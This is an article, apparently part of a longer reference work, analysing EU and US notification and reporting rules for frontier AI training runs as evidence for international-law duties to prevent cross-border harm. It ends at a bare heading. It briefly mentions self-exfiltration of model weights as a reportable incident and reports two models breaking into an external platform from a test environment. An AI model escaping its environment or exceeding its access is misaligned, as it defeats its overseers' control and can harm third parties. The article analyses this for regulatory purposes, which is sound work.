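# Frontier AI notification and licensing rules as state practice on hazardous activities

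## The duty to prevent cross-border harm and how custom is proved

Frontier AI notification and licensing rules are laws and executive measures that place duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some require developers to tell a regulator about a large model they are building. Others require them to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. Licensing rules go further and bar developers from beginning or continuing work until officials give permission. The European Union has a notification duty. The United States federal government imposed a reporting duty in 2023 and later revoked it. California, New York and Illinois have their own laws.

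National rules on frontier AI may also matter in international law. Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states. It arises from a general practice that states accept as law, so lawyers determine what it covers by looking at what states officially do and say, including the laws they pass. One long-standing duty requires a state to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other countries. National AI rules might be evidence about that duty, or evidence of a new one.

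The activity here is the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computers run data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat these steps an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. For language models, a common estimate of a run's FLOP is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers often use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a legal duty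 or presumption applies, partly because a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts.

### The Prevention Articles

The duty to prevent harm abroad developed through disputes between states. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had drifted into the State of Washington, and the tribunal held that Canada had to ensure the smelter stopped causing damage there. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

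The fullest statement of the duty is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or Prevention Articles. The Commission is a body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law for the UN General Assembly. Its last special rapporteur on the subject, the member who led the drafting, recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) that the Commission took the subject up in 1978 because its existing work on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts. That work left out lawful activities, such as nuclear power, that can harm other countries even when the operator takes care.

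The Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of them in 2001, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* listed no convention based on them when it was last updated in 2015. Their status as customary law varies by provision. The International Court of Justice has confirmed that the general duty to protect the environment of other states is part of international law, but the Commission cited no ruling for some of the procedural details, such as the six-month waiting period in article 8.

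Article 1 sets the scope with four criteria. International law must not prohibit the activity. The activity must take place on a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, which makes that state the "State of origin". It must carry a risk of significant harm to another state, and the harm must come about through the activity's physical consequences. The International Law Commission decided against adding a list of hazardous activities because new technology would soon make any list out of date and because the danger usually depends on how and where an operator works. States can still name activities in their own legislation.

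The Commission added the physical criterion to exclude harm that flows from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must follow from that quality. In the Commission's example of a weapons stockpile, the risk of an accidental explosion meets the criterion because it comes from the stored materials, but the risk of war does not, because storing weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in one. This test is awkward to apply to software, since much of the harm that people fear from an AI model depends on what someone later does with it.

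Risk under the Articles is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An operator therefore cannot escape the rules by being ignorant of the danger, and harm that occurs does not prove there was a risk if no such observer could have foreseen it. An activity can also become risky after it begins. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and added that new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure everyone had thought sound.

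Article 2 sets the threshold of risk by combining the probability of an accident with the size of the injury. It covers a range from a high probability of significant harm to a low probability of disastrous harm, which the Commission thought typical of "ultrahazardous" activities. It excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable, but need not be serious or substantial, and it must be measurable by factual and objective standards. The Commission gave no formula for combining probability and harm, and expected a judgment in each case. For frontier AI, the low-probability end of the range matters most, because nobody has yet observed the gravest harms under discussion.

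The central duty, in Article 3, requires the state of origin to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states and, where it cannot rule the harm out, to reduce the risk as far as possible. This is a duty of due diligence, a standard the International Court of Justice has applied in several later cases. It concerns the state's conduct, so a state that took proper care has complied even if an accident happens.

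The International Law Commission described due diligence as the care expected of a good government. More dangerous activities call for stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement, and a rich state with developed institutions must do more than a poor one. The standard also changes over time, because states must keep up with technological and scientific change. A state cannot use its own law to limit its duty. In the Alabama arbitration, over warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. The tribunal preferred a broader American definition and remarked that Britain had overlooked the obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The Sandoz case of 1986 is closer to the regulation of private developers. After the company polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government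 acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

One difficulty in drafting article 3, which also bears on new technology, was how much a state has to know about an activity. Julio Barbosa, the special rapporteur from 1985 to 1996, first proposed that the duties should apply only if the state knew of the activity or had the means of knowing. He later proposed presuming that it did unless the evidence showed otherwise. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries were dissatisfied, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind. An American company had controlled the Indian plant, and the host government might have had no real means of assessing the danger. In the final version, the harm must be foreseeable, and the state must have known of the risk or been in a position where it should have known. The state must also take appropriate steps, on a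 continuing basis, to find out which activities are risky.

The other point was what follows when a state is careless but no harm results. The first special rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed that a failure to take the required steps should not by itself give other states a right of action. Barbosa dropped that sentence but would still have allowed redress only where the failure led to harm. Under the 2001 commentary, which is less definite, a failure of prevention does not make the activity itself unlawful but may engage the state's responsibility.

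Articles 5, 6 and 7 set out the administrative measures that the general duty requires. Under article 5, states must pass the legislation and set up the monitoring needed for prevention. When private companies carry out the activity, the state must establish and apply a suitable regulatory framework, but it need not involve itself in their operations. It may establish and apply the framework before the first company begins.

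Article 6 is a licensing rule. An operator must have the state's permission before it starts any activity within the scope of the Articles, and again before a major change such as extra production capacity or the large-scale use of new technology. The state must extend the requirement to activities already under way, but may give operators time to comply. If an operator breaks the terms, the state must act and, where necessary, withdraw the permission. States may choose the form of authorization, but a public authority must make a decision. A rule that lets a developer file a notice and then go ahead is not authorization in this sense.

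Article 7 requires the state to base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. Operators usually carry out the assessment under official guidelines. The International Law Commission presumed that the state would designate an authority to evaluate the assessment and would accept responsibility for its conclusions. National law determines most of the assessment's content, but it must cover effects on people, property and the environment in other states.

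### Notice to a regulator and notice to other states

Under article 8, if the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm abroad, the state of origin must notify each "State likely to be affected" in good time and send it the information behind the assessment. The state of origin must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorize the activity. These duties apply to private as well as public projects, and states usually send the notification through diplomatic channels.

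If the two governments consult and fail to agree, the state of origin may still proceed, but it must take the other state's interests into account. Article 14 allows it to withhold industrial secrets, information concerning intellectual property and data vital to national security, if it cooperates in good faith and shares as much as it can. That exception could cover much of what an AI developer tells its government. A state that has received no notice can request one under article 11 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it is at risk.

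Article 17 requires the state of origin, once it learns of an emergency involving a hazardous activity, to warn the states at risk immediately and by the fastest means it has. The International Law Commission could point to several treaties with a similar duty, including the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl.

National AI laws also impose duties called notification, but these require a developer to inform its own regulator, whereas articles 8 and 17 require one government to inform another. A company in California could report every training run and every serious incident to the authorities there without Canada or Japan being told. Such reports may help the government meet its duties under articles 5 to 7, and without them it might have nothing to pass on. But the government does not perform its duties under articles 8 and 17 until it contacts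 the other state itself.

### The two-part test for custom

The International Law Commission also wrote the standard guide to proving custom, the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), or 2018 Conclusions. A customary rule exists only if there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, the conviction that international law requires or permits the practice. A practice that lacks it is only a usage, and the Commission uses the phrase "mere aspiration" for a conviction that no practice supports.

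Almost any official conduct can serve as state practice. Legislation, executive orders, administrative regulations and the decisions of national courts all count, and none automatically ranks above the others. Conduct within a state's own borders also counts, so a statute that binds only domestic companies can qualify. Other states must know about the conduct, so a confidential arrangement between a government and an AI developer does not count until they learn of it. Company conduct, such as a developer's promise to test its models before release, is not state practice, although it may prompt state practice, such as a statute that makes those tests compulsory.

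A lawyer has to assess a state's practice on a matter as a whole. If the state's organs disagree, or one organ changes course, that practice may carry less weight. The United Nations commentary illustrates this with a dispute about whether a state is immune from claims over the acts of its armed forces in wartime. Italy relied on a judgment of the Greek Supreme Court that denied immunity. But the Greek government had refused to enforce that judgment, another high Greek court had taken the opposite view, and the Supreme Court itself later changed its position. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice, taken together, contradicted Italy's argument. Similarly, in a federal state, the central government's practice usually counts for more than that of a constituent unit. The European Union's own practice can also count where its members have transferred powers to it.

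Practice must also be general, which means sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent. No fixed number of states settles the question. Lawyers must look in particular at specially affected states, those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule. For a rule on navigation at sea, these include coastal states and the states whose flags ships fly. The term does not refer to a state's power. No minimum period applies, though some time has to pass. A practice can be general despite a few inconsistencies, but not if states diverge substantially. In the Fisheries case, the Court declined to find a general ten-mile rule because some states had adopted a ten-mile limit and others different limits.

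*Opinio juris* must then be proved separately. One document can be evidence of both state practice and *opinio juris*, but a lawyer has to examine it separately for each. The United Nations commentary treats national legislation with some caution as evidence of *opinio juris*, since it most often results from political choices. A statute is much better evidence if the government stated, for instance when it introduced the bill, that customary law requires the measure. Practice that places a heavy burden on a state, or runs against its clear interests, is also more likely to reflect a sense of obligation.

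The silence of other states can also be evidence of acceptance, but only if they knew of the practice and the circumstances called for a response. Silence about AI rules will rarely be useful evidence, because a law that burdens a state's own developers gives foreign governments little to protest about.

### The North Sea and Asylum cases

Two judgments show why a record of similar conduct does not establish a rule. In the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed off their coasts. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which draws the boundary so that every point on it is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. The 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf provided for that method but did not bind West Germany. Denmark and the Netherlands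 therefore argued that equidistance had since become customary law, partly through the convention's influence and partly through later state practice. The parties' pleadings included some fifteen boundaries that followed the method.

The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1969, by 11 votes to 6 according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they had presumably been applying the treaty. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states believed customary law required them to use equidistance, and it noted that there were plenty of other reasons to use it. Most of the boundaries were also poor precedents because they lay between opposite coasts, whereas the German dispute concerned adjacent ones.

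The Court reasoned that even many more boundaries of the same kind would not have proved a customary rule, because states must act in the belief that a rule of law obliges them to. The judges gave the example of diplomatic ceremony, whose rules states follow almost invariably out of courtesy, convenience or tradition. On this reasoning, fifty national AI laws with identical compute thresholds would not create a customary rule if the legislatures had passed them only to protect their own citizens.

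The claim in the International Court of Justice's *Asylum Case (Colombia / Peru)* (1950) was weaker because the practice was inconsistent. Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre led a Peruvian party that the government blamed for a military rebellion in October 1948. In January 1949 he took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia classified him as a political refugee and asked Peru to let him leave safely. It argued that a Latin American regional custom allowed the state granting asylum to decide alone whether the offence was political, and that this decision bound the other state.

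The Court required Colombia to prove a constant and uniform usage that expressed a right of one state and a duty of the other. Colombia offered treaties and a large number of past cases. Several of the treaties did not contain the rule. The conventions of 1933 and 1939 did, but no more than eleven states had ratified the first and two the second, and Peru had ratified neither. Colombia also had not shown that governments respected the decisions in the past cases out of duty rather than political expediency. The judges found too much contradiction and fluctuation, in both conduct and official views, to identify any usage that states accepted as law. They added that Peru had in any event repudiated the supposed custom by not ratifying the two conventions.

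A shorter passage in the judgment is just as useful for AI rules. The International Court of Justice accepted that embassies granting asylum often requested a safe-conduct at once, without waiting for the local government to ask that the refugee leave. But the embassy wanted the refugee to go, and the government was often glad to see a political opponent leave the country. Those shared wishes were enough to explain the practice, so it did not show that the government had a legal duty to grant the safe-conduct. Most regulation can also be explained by motives other than international legal duty. Anyone who treats an AI statute as evidence of custom therefore has to show that its sponsors also had international law in mind.

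### Three claims that a national AI law might support

**Claim (a)**, the most ambitious of the three, is that a new customary rule requires states to notify or license large training runs. Both parts of the test must be met for that particular rule: widespread and consistent practice, including by specially affected states, and separate evidence that states believe international law obliges them to act. Laws that require developers to notify regulators could at most support a duty to collect such notices. A duty to warn other governments would need examples of governments giving such warnings, and a law that requires only notice does not count as practice in favour of licensing.

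**Claim (b)** is that large training runs already fall within the existing duty of prevention. This claim does not require proof of a new custom, because the 2018 Conclusions allow some cautious deduction from a general rule already supported by practice and *opinio juris*, and the Prevention Articles contain no closed list of activities. It does require showing that training runs meet the criteria of articles 1 and 2, above all the physical one. A national law is relevant here mainly because its text and legislative history show what risks legislators saw. Its repeal would weaken claim (a) directly, since a state's reversals reduce the weight of its practice, but would not change the physical facts on which claim (b) depends.

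**Claim (c)** is that such laws show what due diligence requires. If one well-resourced government can identify large training runs, demand safety plans and receive incident reports, it becomes harder for a similar government to argue that these steps were unreasonable or that it could not have known of the danger. A law can serve as this kind of evidence even if the legislature felt no international obligation. But claim (c) depends largely on claim (b), because a state owes this care only for activities that carry the relevant kind of risk. The exception is the duty to find out which activities carry that risk, which a state owes even before anyone has settled whether training runs do. A notification law is one way to perform that duty.

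## The European Union's notification duty for models with systemic risk

The European Union's rules for the most capable AI models form one chapter of the AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted in June 2024. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states and is based on Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The rules on general-purpose models are based on Article 114, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones so that its internal market works properly. Many EU product safety laws are also based on this article. Article 16 concerns personal data and supports the Act's limits on biometric identification by the police.

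The Act's declared purposes match that basis. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, restates them as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the aim for the most advanced models is to make developers assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these statements mentions a duty owed to countries outside the EU.

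The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company's location does not matter, so an American developer that offers a chatbot in France is a provider. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Systemic risk and the presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

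A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a rough test, which a model passes if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech passes this test but is not general-purpose, because its tasks are too narrow. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

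The notification duty applies only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities" and has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the model. In a set of questions and answers, the European Commission described systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

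The definition in Article 3(65) overlaps only partly with the Prevention Articles. "Reasonably foreseeable" is close to the Prevention Articles' objective test of risk, but the definition has no physical criterion, and a model can qualify through its commercial reach alone. Classifying a model under the Act therefore does not prove that training it carries the kind of risk the Prevention Articles cover.

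High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. This standard is relative, and the European Commission expects it to rise as models improve, so a model that met it in 2025 might not meet it two years later.

According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

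Article 51 also requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as under review. If the threshold covers dozens of models, it is weaker evidence that lawmakers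 regard each one as exceptionally dangerous.

### Estimating training compute

A developer has to estimate its compute to know whether the presumption applies. One of the two methods the European Commission accepts is the common estimate of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. It suits dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. The factor of six reflects roughly two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

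Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.6 times the EU threshold. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in either direction, but even an estimate 30% lower, about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would clearly exceed the threshold.

Under the other method, which is based on hardware, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In its worked example, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip and a utilisation of 50%. On those figures, 10,000 chips would need about 84 days for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run and would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on about the 24th day.

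The cumulative total includes the compute used for pre-training (the main training run), for later fine-tuning that adapts the model, and for generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. A model whose main run takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below the threshold at first, but would exceed it after another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning and private data generation.

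When counting the computation used for a model, a developer may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Because of the distillation exclusion, a very capable model can stay below 10²⁵ FLOP in this count. The European Commission can still designate such a model as having systemic risk.

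### When a developer must notify

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". Without the second trigger, a developer could wait to notify the Commission until training had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, which in the example would be more than three weeks into the run.

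Recital 112, part of the Act's preamble, explains why earlier notice is practical. Training takes considerable planning, and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines add that, because this planning happens before the large pre-training run, developers should estimate the total compute before that run starts. If the estimate is over 10²⁵ FLOP, the two-week notification period begins. If it is under, the developer must monitor its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life and notify the Commission once it becomes clear that the total will exceed the threshold.

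Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model completes its estimate on 1 March and plans to start training on 20 March. On the Commission's reading, it must notify by 15 March. If it planned to start on 5 March, it could lawfully begin training first and still have until 15 March to notify. The Act ties the deadline to what the developer knows, so the authorities may not hear about a run before it starts.

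The notification can be short. It must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving the estimated compute to two significant figures and describing how the developer estimated it. This part of the guidelines does not require a safety plan or an assessment of possible harm unless the developer wants to contest the classification.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission expected developers to notify it within two weeks of that date if they had already trained a large model for later release, or were training or planning one. Developers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

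A company that modifies someone else's model can also become subject to the duty. As a rule of thumb, it becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When it issued the guidelines, the European Commission thought few modifications would meet the test.

### Arguing for an exception, and designation

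When a developer notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite meeting the condition, but it must produce the evidence. Developers usually argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission expects them to support this with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises them to add details of the model's design, data and training methods. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

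Safeguards against misuse are not a valid argument against classifying a model as having systemic risk. The European Commission considers that a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its developer must continue to assess and reduce. The classification depends on what the model could do, and safeguards count only towards compliance afterwards.

Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must let the developer see a draft decision and respond to it. Raising the argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts the argument, the additional duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially.

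The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its results on tests of ability and autonomy. Reach in the EU market is also a criterion. A model is presumed to have a high impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the number of registered end-users also counts.

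Annex XIII combines signs of dangerous capability with signs of market success. A designation based on biological or cyber capabilities would be better evidence of a hazardous activity than one based mainly on the number of business users, so anyone citing a designation as such evidence would have to look at the Commission's reasons.

If a developer does not notify the European Commission, the Commission may still designate the model and fine the developer, whose duties date back to the moment the model met the condition. When the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer owes the duties only from the time it learns of the decision. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

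### The duties that follow

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

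According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the second duty covers risks "at Union level", including those from a model's development, sale and use. The European Commission treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run. On that reading, a developer planning to release a model in the EU has to manage its risks during training. The AI Office counts self-exfiltration, where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems, as a serious incident.

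Article 55 is brief, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts wrote. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show that it complies by other means. Signatories assess four kinds of risk: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Before placing a model on the EU market, they must send the AI Office a report that describes the model, the risks and the safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable.

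The Code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These harms are closer than the compute threshold to the physical damage in the Prevention Articles. But the list covers what may go wrong once a model exists, and signing the Code is voluntary.

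### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, evaluate models, have a model recalled from the market and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also restrict market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines go up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

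Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Shortly before the new powers took effect, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint suggests that the legal duty to report incidents had not yet given the authorities early knowledge of them. Such knowledge matters for claim (c), which treats these laws as evidence of what due diligence requires.

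The 2026 amendments left this part of the Act almost untouched. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not amend the definition of systemic risk, Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII or the provision on fines for these developers. The closest change was to Article 56, which no longer lets the European Commission make a code of practice generally valid through an implementing act. The Omnibus also restated the terms on which the Commission may change the compute threshold. Its best-known effect was to postpone duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category covering uses such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Steptoe noted in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

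### Why notification is not a licence

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission but does not have to wait for an answer before starting or continuing training, so the duty is not a licensing rule. The Commission's decision on a contested notification settles only whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A developer that loses has more duties but may continue the training run.

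Signatories of the Code of Practice must submit their report before the model reaches the market, but they do not need the AI Office's approval. The European Commission can intervene against a model that breaks the rules or poses a serious risk, and a recall may cost the developer as much as a refused permit. However, the Commission would still be intervening against an activity that the developer was free to begin.

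Notification under the AI Act therefore does not amount to the prior permission required by article 6 of the Prevention Articles or the notice to other governments required by article 8. Officials outside the EU could find a model on the European Commission's public list, but Article 52 does not oblige the Commission to contact them.

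## The United States federal reporting duty, its revocation and what followed

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to report large training runs, almost two years before the EU's notification duty began to apply. An executive order is a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025. In June 2026, his administration began to intervene in the release of particular models, and commentators disagree about whether the United States now has a licensing system.

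### Reports under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". The definition covered models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, learned from broad data and worked in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

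The definition's examples of those tasks included helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards prevented users from accessing these abilities. The European Commission takes the same position on safeguards under the AI Act. Unlike the EU's criteria for systemic risk, the definition did not refer to a model's commercial reach.

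Each company had to describe its ongoing and planned training, including how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, for which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance. Until it did, companies had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself.

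The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models the duty covered, and until then it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been well below the US threshold. The order counted integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic.

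For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. A developer with 10,000 H100 chips running at 50% of their peak speed would reach 10²³ operations in under six hours and 10²⁶ in about 234 days.

Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, for machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second. That is the combined peak speed of about 101,000 H100 chips. Running at half its peak speed, such a cluster would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. The government would have learned from these reports who could carry out a very large training run, even if the owner had not yet planned one.

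The legal basis for both duties was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defence. Biden said the reports were meant to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Another part of section 4.2 used a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This part required the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The concern was harm to Americans from people abroad. Biden's message to Congress, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, described malicious cyber activity as an extraordinary threat to the security, foreign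 policy and economy of the United States.

The order's opening sections named a wider set of dangers, including fraud, discrimination, disinformation, the displacement of workers, and security risks involving biotechnology, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure. Biden also promised to work with other countries, including competitors, so that AI would benefit the whole world. He presented this cooperation as American leadership and did not describe it as an obligation to other states.

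### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Commerce collected the first reports through a mandatory survey. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, issued the survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

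Under the proposal, a company would email the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned one within six months. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would then send detailed questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and another seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

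With fixed reporting dates, a company could begin a training run before its notice was due. If it decided on 20 January to begin a run on 1 March, its next notice would not be due until 15 April, more than six weeks after training began. The EU's two-week deadline would require an earlier notice in that case. For a run planned long in advance, however, the American system could have given the government up to six months' warning.

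The proposal also changed the definition of a large cluster, raising the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. The Bureau kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models and planned a separate survey for those trained on biological data. The rules would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States.

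The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and noted that the 10²⁶ figure was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The small number of companies makes the proposal look more like regulation of exceptional projects than of AI development generally, although the Bureau expected that number to grow. It expected the survey to take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year.

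Most of the reasons the Bureau gave concerned military supply. Makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment were already using AI, and the government wanted to know whether American companies would produce enough suitable models or whether it should stimulate their development. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence products, where accidents could kill people. The last reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use such models to develop weapons. The proposal was partly a safety measure and partly a way to find out what industry could supply. States do not usually consider promoting an activity they regard as hazardous, though governments have both promoted nuclear power and treated it as hazardous.

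Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which gave the Bureau its power to demand the reports, would also have made them confidential. The proposal required no approval before a training run and had no procedure for stopping one.

The Bureau appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced the Bureau's agenda for spring 2025, which still listed the reporting requirements at the "final rule stage" after Trump had revoked the order behind them. This is weak evidence that the Trump administration meant to adopt them, because the entry was not marked as new and had probably carried over from an earlier agenda. The Bureau's power to demand information comes from the Defense Production Act and an earlier executive order, so a future administration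 could bring back the reports without a new statute.

### Revocation and the order against state laws

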